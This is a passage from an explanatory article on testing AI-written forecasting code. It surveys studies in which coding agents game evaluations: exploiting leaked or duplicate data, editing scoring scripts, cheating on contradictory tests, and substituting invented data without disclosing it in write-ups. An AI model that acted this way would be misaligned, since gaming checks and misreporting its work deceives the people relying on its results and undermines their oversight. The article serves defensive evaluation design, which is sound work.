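- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips, so no model can average more than 50% correct on new data.

The researchers ran seven agents, each on 180 tasks. Half the runs included a rule that a better score does not count if it depends on leakage, duplicates, overlapping sources or a similar shortcut. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged whether each submission was reward hacking. The table gives the average of their verdicts.

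| Agent | Hacking without the rule | Hacking with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The judges classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, and the rule lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4 accounts for much of that drop, and the increase for DeepSeek could be due to chance. Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among the Kimi runs that logged experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

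The figure for agents not given the rule probably overstates dishonesty. Using a source's past average is normal practice when a model will serve the same sources, as when a retailer forecasts sales for its existing shops. The basic instructions did not mention that the real test would involve new sources, and their sample experiment log included an attempt to use group averages. The 54.0% is stronger evidence of dishonesty because those agents were told not to rely on overlapping sources or duplicates.

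The agents' comments also suggest a mixture of motives. Another language model read the comments from the 681 runs that both judges had classed as hacking. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent described the shortcut but presented it as a successful method, which could be gaming or a misunderstanding. In 16.6%, the agent explicitly questioned whether the method was valid. Most of the other runs contained only general remarks about overfitting.

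The rule changed the agents' comments more than their code. Where an agent hacked the same dataset with and without the rule, the share of runs with explicit doubts was 9.7% without it and 26.5% with it. In a smaller trial, the researchers also required the agent to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure. Among runs that logged an experiment, the hacking rate was 56.3% with this requirement and 55.6% without it. Asking an agent to be careful may therefore make its write-up more candid, but the model still needs to be tested.

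The judges classed only 16.3% of runs on the no-signal task as hacking, compared with 82.5% for repeated sources and 72.5% for near-duplicates. The no-signal task is the closest to forecasting a random walk, because the correct conclusion is that the inputs are useless.

Reward hacking here can result from trial and error. With 100 rows, the public test set has only 20 labels. A random set of predictions gets at least 14 of them right about 6% of the time, but the best of 30 independent sets does so about 83% of the time. An agent that keeps its best score can therefore report 70% accuracy without copying a label.

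The other 83.7% of runs were not necessarily honest reports of no signal. Agents often read the public test labels and used them to compare models, which the instructions prohibited. The judges counted this as hacking only if the submitted code exploited the labels or its hidden score was not near chance. They disagreed most on this task, putting the hacking rate at 11.7% and 21.0%.

### Changes to the scoring code

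An agent that can edit the scoring script can raise its score without exploiting a shortcut in the data. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this in *RewardHackingAgents* with three tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising images and classifying the sentiment of short texts. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the training code, the test data and the scoring script. It was told to improve the score, and the instructions did not suggest tampering.

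The agents tried to change the scoring in half of these runs. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the script outside the folder, none of the changes affected it. This protection increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%. For a control agent that changed nothing, full protection added only about 2%, so most of the extra time came from how the active agents behaved.

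The rate of one half is weak evidence about current systems. The agents used TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small, old models, and the study counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, even a clumsy one. The study also pooled equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so a rate of exactly one half with both language models could mean that one design always edited the script and the other never did.

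The result for the protections is more general because the researchers also tested them against scripted attacks. Locking the scoring script stopped every attempt to falsify the score but left the test answers readable during training. Blocking access to the answers kept them from being read but left the score open to falsification. Only the two measures together stopped every attack. None of the unscripted agents tried to read test data during training, although the logging could miss reads by separate programs.

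Access to the scoring code may also encourage gaming. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Substitutions that the write-up leaves out

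*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a research project and write the paper. The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. To detect cheating, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers.

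Neither system did so, but both sometimes replaced the data. In one run with a ceiling of 70%, Agent Laboratory reported 71.0% after using only part of the benchmark. In another it invented a dataset, citing faster training or prototyping in its log. It did not disclose the change in either paper. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five runs and did not always disclose it. The unreported substitutions are examples of an undisclosed fallback, in which a system switches to something easier to run and leaves the switch out of the write-up.

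Some of the models also look like trivial predictors. In five of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported a test accuracy within half a percentage point of 50%, the score a model would get on this balanced dataset by always answering "accept". The accuracies alone don't show whether those models gave a constant answer or guessed at random. But Agent Laboratory reported the poor scores, so a reader could see that the models had failed.

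The researchers then had a language model audit the projects for flaws such as using test scores to choose which result to report. Its yes-or-no verdicts were 51% accurate, close to chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% accurate when it also had the logs and code. Reviewers of forecasting code should therefore ask for the logs and code, but they shouldn't rely on the model's verdict alone, since it was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

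Logs matter most when a model games the score through repeated selection. In BaitBench's no-signal task, both judges agreed on 41 cases of hacking, and in all of them the evidence came from the history of the run, not from anything directly visible in the submitted code.

### Why hidden tests caught one kind of gaming and missed another

Results from BaitBench and EvilGenie seem to conflict on how much hidden tests help detect hacking. In BaitBench's two regression tasks, the median gap between the public and hidden RMSE was 1.005 for hacked runs and 0.012 for the rest. On the no-signal task, the corresponding gaps in accuracy were 25 and 0.5 percentage points. In EvilGenie, hidden tests added little to what a language model detected by reading the code alone.

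EvilGenie withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three used crude rules that do not solve the problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other crude solutions, all from Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, passed every visible and hidden test.

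GPT-5, acting as a judge, caught every confirmed case on problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm. The judge comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, counting those on the faulty problems. Human reviewers mainly checked submissions that an automatic method had flagged, so the judges may have missed other cases. The programs were short, and Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder in larger projects.

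The two studies built their hidden tests differently. BaitBench's hidden data lack the pattern that the shortcut needs, so a lookup must fail. EvilGenie's hidden tests are a random part of the same collection as the visible ones, so a rule that exploits a weakness of the whole collection can pass both. The gap in BaitBench is also partly circular as evidence, because the judges saw the hidden scores before giving their verdicts.

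One solution in EvilGenie is almost exactly the "never" forecast. Claude Code's program properly computed the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. If that is true of the visible tests, it is probably true of a random hidden sample too.

A withheld test period is also unlikely to expose a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If persistence has an R² of 0.96 in the public period, it will probably score about the same in a hidden period from the same series, because it did not memorise anything. Hidden data can expose memorised answers and lucky selection, but catching persistence requires comparing the model with the naive forecast or testing it on a series where repeating the last value fails.

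### Rates for the newest models

The models in these studies are no longer the latest. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with reward hacking as one of its 17 benchmarks. The company pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates over 25 scenarios:

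| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

The 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in BaitBench and the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 in the tracker are not directly comparable, because the tasks are different and BaitBench counts some uses of the data that an analyst might consider legitimate. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has almost solved the problem. The spread within the tracker is more informative because the models faced the same benchmark, and it shows that the choice of model can change the risk greatly.

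At the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent has about a 55% chance of gaming at least one of 100 tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), assuming the cases are independent. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. Ordinary forecasting work may offer fewer opportunities for gaming than scenarios designed to expose it, but a team that accepts hundreds of AI-written models should check every one, whichever agent wrote it.

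## Writing an acceptance test that trivial predictors fail

A team that receives many models needs to automate the checks it uses to decide whether to accept a model or its code. Together, these automated checks are called an acceptance test. A trivial predictor would pass most existing tests of machine learning code.

### What tests check now

An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. In *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2024) searched 297,800 notebooks (documents that combine code with its output) and found assertions in only 8.5% of them. Of the 82 assertions they studied closely, 40 checked the shape or validity of the data. Eleven checked the model's performance, mostly against values fixed in advance, and one checked for leakage. None compared the model with a simpler one.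 More often, the notebooks print the score for someone to read.

One of the eleven requires an accuracy very close to 0.9667, which 29 correct answers out of 30 would give. A trivial predictor with that accuracy passes, while a model that gets all 30 right fails.

Established software projects use similar checks. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,588 test cases from 11 open-source projects. About 17% accepted any result within a set range, sometimes in the form "error < threshold", though many of these test a calculation rather than a model's accuracy. Only 0.24% used backtesting, which runs a model on past data as if it were making live forecasts. That figure is low partly because many of the projects do something other than forecasting, such as speech recognition.

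Software can also write the assertions. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (Yao, Nimje and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs a notebook several times, records the results and turns them into assertions that allow for random variation. It produced 21,542 assertions for 585 notebooks, including 2,442 about model performance. These help detect when a later change breaks something. But if the notebook was already repeating the last value as its forecast when the assertions were generated, they will check that it still does.

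Better advice has existed at least since 2017, when *The ML Test Score*, a Google checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues, recommended regularly testing a model against a very simple one. Microsoft's *ML model production checklist* includes checking whether the model beats a baseline, and suggests using a simple threshold, a random guess or a very basic linear model as the baseline.

A ready-made check can still use the wrong baseline. *SimpleModelComparison*, in the Deepchecks testing library, compares a model with the training mean or most common class, random guesses, or a small decision tree. It reports a skill score called "gain", with a default minimum of 0.1. None of these baselines repeats the last value or the last season, so persistence, which only repeats the last value, can pass. On a stationary series with an autocorrelation of 0.98, persistence has a gain of 0.96 over the mean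 in squared error. Even if the tree receives the last value as an input, its default depth limits it to eight different outputs, and persistence would still have a gain of about 0.45 over the tree on normally distributed data.

The test has to calculate the naive forecasts' errors on the same data as the model's, because persistence can pass even a raised fixed threshold when the data change. If persistence had an R² of 0.96 last year, a threshold of 0.97 would have rejected it. But if the autocorrelation rises from 0.98 to 0.99 this year, persistence will have an R² of 0.98 and pass.

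### Building the test

The developer should deliver a program that takes the data available at one moment and returns a forecast. The evaluator should run it together with the reference predictors and calculate the scores, because the evaluator can't tell from a table of finished forecasts how they were produced.

```
for each forecast origin t in the hidden period:
    past = all data available at t, and nothing later
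    save model(past), the outcome, and ref(past) for each reference
require every forecast to be a valid number

for each reference:
    skill = 1 - MSE(model) / MSE(reference)
    low = lower end of the 95% block bootstrap interval for skill
    require skill >= margin and low > 0
```

The evaluator writes the references and fits anything they need, such as the calendar averages and the blend's weight, on the training data. The model has to beat every reference by the margin. The condition on the interval makes it harder to pass by luck.

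The check should accept a model only if skill >= margin, rather than reject it if skill < margin. In Python, any "less than" comparison with an invalid number (NaN) is false, so the second version would accept a model whose skill is NaN, for example because one of its forecasts was missing.

Using one scoring program for every model also avoids accidental differences. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *TSFLAB* that the official code for Informer, a well-known forecasting model, mistakenly left out the last batch of test data, and that this influenced the settings of many later studies. In their system, coding agents only specify which experiment to run, and a shared program splits the data, fits the scaling on the training part and computes the scores.

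**The test should score forecasts for a later period that the author has never seen.** Ideally, this period begins after the author submits the code. Otherwise, the evaluator should withhold the most recent data and run the program without internet access, so that it can't look up public data such as electricity demand, which is often published. If a language model wrote the code, the period should also begin after that model's release, because the model may write events from its training data into the program.

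Software testers normally compare a program's output with a known right answer. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) explains that machine learning programs often have no such answer, and describes metamorphic testing as an alternative. The tester changes an input and checks whether the output changes as expected. For instance, a demand forecast for a hot afternoon should rise if the temperature input rises.

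```
for each group of inputs that the specification says the model uses:
    shuffle the group across similar dates and forecast again
    require MSE to rise by at least the agreed percentage
```

The shuffling check needs a minimum rise in error because a program could return the last value plus a thousandth of the temperature, which would make it respond to temperature without getting anything useful from it. Shuffling temperatures only among similar dates, such as the same hour in the same month, avoids pairing a midsummer temperature with a day in January. If a model legitimately uses only the past values of its own series, the evaluator can instead test it on an artificial series where copying the last value fails.

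An acceptance test should check whether the model detects the events that matter. The drought model that never detected a drought had the highest skill score in its study, so a test based only on squared error would have accepted it.

```
turn each forecast into "warning" or "no warning"
require hit rate >= agreed minimum
require share of correct warnings >= agreed minimum
require event score(model) > event score(reference) for each reference
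```

The event score can be the critical success index or a chance-corrected score. If the hidden period contains only a few events, the result is too uncertain to decide whether the model passes, so the evaluator needs a longer period.

An evaluator can read the training code and logs to check that the prediction function calls the trained model, look for error-handling code that returns the last value, and count how many versions the author tried. One check that is easy to automate is retraining the model from scratch and comparing its forecasts with the submitted version's, allowing for random variation. Breck and colleagues also suggest training for a few steps to see whether the error falls, or checking that the model can memorise a small dataset. A placeholder that always returns the last value would fail both tests.

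Some fixed rules in the code are acceptable. Liu and colleagues describe a program, written by TimeRSI's coding agent, that forecasts zero orders on certain holidays, but only if the data contain at least four such holidays and at least 80% of them had no orders. The complete program lowered the error on that task by 6.7%.

### Testing the test

Before using the test, the evaluator should submit some trivial predictors and confirm that they fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It passes because the right response to some requests is to change nothing, such as when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the score depends mainly on the final state of the database.

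The table shows how six trivial predictors should fare when the author claims to have a model that uses several inputs.

| Submission | Skill against the references | Shuffled inputs | Event check | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | Caught | Caught | Caught: only ties with its own reference | Caught |
| Seasonal repeat | Caught | Caught | Caught: only ties with its own reference | Caught |
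| Training mean | Caught | Caught | Caught: no warnings | Caught |
| "Never" | Caught | Caught | Caught: no warnings | Caught |
| Blend of persistence and climatology | **Only if the blend is a reference** | Caught | Usually caught: too few warnings | Caught |
| Lookup of public answers | **Only on hidden data** | Not reliably | **Only on hidden data** | Caught |

For "never", the comparison uses the Brier score and includes both "never" and the base rate among the references.

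The blend of persistence and climatology needs to be a reference itself because its squared error can be up to 25% lower than that of either part. A test that uses only those two as references and requires a 10% improvement could therefore accept the blend. Other mixtures, such as an average of yesterday's and last week's values, can have the same advantage. The evaluator can cover many of them at once by using the training data to fit a linear regression on all the naive forecasts, then adding the result to the references.

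The lookup may pass the shuffling check for the wrong reason. If it finds each answer by matching the input row, shuffling the inputs prevents a match and the error rises, as it would for a real model. Testing on hidden data avoids this problem because the lookup has no stored answers for those rows.

The test also has to accept a model that should pass. The evaluator can build an artificial series by adding a known effect of one input to a random walk, then submit a regression that uses that input. If the regression fails, the test may have a bug, or the test period may be too short.

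A trial run of a test for coding agents can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought of. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) runs several agents on each new task, then reviews the transcripts, partly with a language model. It redesigns any task in which an agent finds a shortcut, such as a scoring script left where the agent could read it.

### An example: hourly electricity demand

The numbers in this example are invented. A utility wants to forecast demand six hours ahead so that it can start a reserve generator in time. Its specification requires R² above 0.9. Demand averages 500 megawatts (MW), with a standard deviation of 100 MW in the withheld test year.

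Two developers submit models. Model A is a neural network that uses past demand. Model B is a set of decision trees that also uses the temperature forecast for the target hour. The calendar average is the mean demand for that hour of the week and time of year. The blend adds 0.7 times the latest departure from that average.

| Forecast | MSE (MW²) | R² | "R² above 0.9" | Skill against the blend |
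|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 16,500 | −0.65 | Fail | −26 |
| Training mean | 10,000 | 0 | Fail | −15 |
| Same hour last week | 1,680 | 0.832 | Fail | −1.75 |
| Calendar average | 1,200 | 0.880 | Fail | −0.96 |
| Same hour yesterday | 960 | 0.904 | Pass | −0.57 |
| Model A | 660 | 0.934 | Pass | −0.08 |
| Blend | 612 | 0.939 | Pass | 0 |
| Model B | 490 | 0.951 | Pass | 0.20 |

The original specification accepts both models, but it also accepts a forecast that repeats yesterday's values. Comparing the models only with that forecast would not be enough, because model A has a skill of 0.31 against it. Only the comparison with the blend shows that the network is less accurate than a formula with one weight.

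The utility also cares about peaks. Demand exceeded 700 MW in 180 hours of the test year, and the generator is needed in those hours.

| Forecast | Peak hours caught | False alarms | Share of warnings correct | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour yesterday | 100 (56%) | 80 | 56% | 0.38 |
| Blend | 70 (39%) | 30 | 70% | 0.33 |
| Model B | 120 (67%) | 60 | 67% | 0.50 |

The blend has a lower squared error than yesterday's values but misses more peaks, so which reference is harder to beat depends on whether the test checks squared error or peaks. Model B beats both references. Shuffling its temperature inputs raises its MSE from 490 to 640, above the blend's 612, so its advantage over the blend depends on the temperature forecast.

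A corrected specification could read:

1. Deliver a program that forecasts hourly demand six hours ahead from the data available at the time. The utility will run it on a year of data that the developer has not seen.
2. The mean squared error must be at least 10% lower than that of each of the six naive forecasts: the last value, the training mean, the same hour yesterday, the same hour last week, the calendar average and the blend. The 95% interval for each skill score, from a bootstrap with one-week blocks, must lie above zero.
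3. The forecasts must catch at least 60% of the hours above 700 MW, and at least 60% of the warnings must be correct. The critical success index must be higher than that of every naive forecast.
4. Shuffling the temperature forecasts among days in the same month must raise the mean squared error by at least 10%.
5. Deliver the training code and a log of every version tried. The utility will retrain the model.
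6. If no model meets these conditions, deliver the comparison and the best naive forecast, labelled as such.

Model B's interval against the blend runs from 0.11 to 0.29, so it passes the second condition, as well as the third and fourth. The 10% margin corresponds to an R² of about 0.945 in this test year, but that figure isn't in the specification because it will be different next year.

### When a language model writes the code

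The last condition matters most when the developer is a coding agent. If no honest model can pass and the agent has no other acceptable answer, it can only fail or cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how agents behave in this situation. It changed the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

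On short problems, the rate of cheating depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the specification and not to change the tests. When they were instructed more strictly to stop if they found a faulty test, explain the fault and not tailor the code to it, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%, while o3's fell only to 33%.

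On larger tasks that involved fixing bugs in real software, a similarly strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the task by submitting a request for human help worked much better, lowering the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

These models are more than a year old, but *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that adding one sentence still greatly reduced cheating by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also found that agents that had cheated admitted it when asked for a final report.

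Instructions for a forecasting agent should name the reference forecasts and the margin by which a model must beat them, and say that "no model beat the naive forecast" is a complete and acceptable answer. They should ask the agent to log every version it tries and to state in a final report what the submitted code does, including any fallback it uses when the main model fails. The log is still needed to check that the agent really tried, because otherwise giving up immediately would be the easiest way to finish.

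The agent should have no access to the hidden data, the scoring program or the file that stores the results. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original problems. Tests that the agents could read but not change restored honest performance, though they didn't prevent code written to fit specific tests. An easy compromise in forecasting is to give the agent one period to experiment on and keep a later one for the evaluator.

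Liu and colleagues' TimeRSI uses a coding agent to write programs around a fixed forecasting model. The agent gets detailed feedback on an early set of past forecasts, the adaptation set, and may revise its program up to six times. Only after the revisions end does the system score the candidates on a later set, the selection set, to decide which to keep. The candidate programs never receive values from after the forecast origin.

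On reported COVID-19 figures from nine countries, the two sets favoured different programs. The errors below are MASE, so lower is better.

| Program | Adaptation set | Selection set |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 without changes | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Revision 1: logarithms | 4.18 | 4.21 |
| Revision 5: damping based on length of growth | 2.73 | 4.11 |
| Revision 6: milder damping | 2.84 | 3.79 |

Revision 5 had the lowest adaptation error (the error on the data the agent had worked with), but the system chose revision 6 because it did better on the later data. For the same reason, the system chose revision 4 for forecasts of free parking spaces, although revision 6 had a lower adaptation error.

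The selection score is also a biased estimate of future accuracy, because the system picked the program that scored best on it. An unbiased estimate needs data from a third period, and this study used the benchmark's official test data. For COVID-19, revision 6 had a 25% lower error than unchanged TimesFM-3 on the selection set, but the finished system's error was only 8% lower on the test data. For parking, the gain rose from 2% on the selection set to 5% on the test data. Liu and colleagues picked these tasks as examples, so these results don't show how large the change usually is.

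TimeRSI always keeps the unchanged forecasting model among its final candidates, so it can use that model if no revision helps. An acceptance test can likewise always include the best naive forecast as a candidate, labeled by name.

### What a strict test costs

**Good models can fail when the test period is short.** In the electricity example, a full year of data gives a standard error of about 0.046 for the skill against the blend, and a model with a true skill of 0.20 would pass about 98% of the time. With eight weeks of data, the standard error rises to about 0.117. The same model would then pass only about 40% of the time, because it needs a measured skill of about 0.23 for its interval to exclude zero.

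A model that fails the test may still be useful. With eight weeks of data, model B's interval might run from −0.03 to 0.43, which includes both no gain and a very large one. It makes sense to record such a result as undecided, keep using the naive forecast and run the model in the background until there are enough data to decide.

**A margin can be set too high.** A model whose true skill equals the margin will fail about half the time, so a team that sets the margin at the gain it hopes for would often reject a model that achieves it. The margin may even exceed the best possible skill. If the unpredictable part of demand has a variance of 450 MW², the highest possible skill against the blend is 1 − 450/612, or 0.26. A model could then reach a margin of 0.30 only by cheating or luck, as with the tasks in ImpossibleBench.

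**Repeated submissions make the hidden data a less reliable test.** A model exactly as accurate as the blend has about a 1.5% chance of reaching a skill of 0.10 by luck in the year-long test. If developers submit 50 such models with independent errors, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes. Detailed scores make this worse because developers can use them to tune the next version. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, although it also raised the success rate on the original problems from 80% to 83%.

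Developers should get detailed feedback from the open period, but only a pass or fail from the hidden one. The evaluator should limit and count submissions, and replace the hidden period once developers have used it many times. Forecasters have an advantage here because each new month provides data that nobody could have seen. Collecting a useful new test period takes months for hourly demand, but could take many years for a quarterly economic series.
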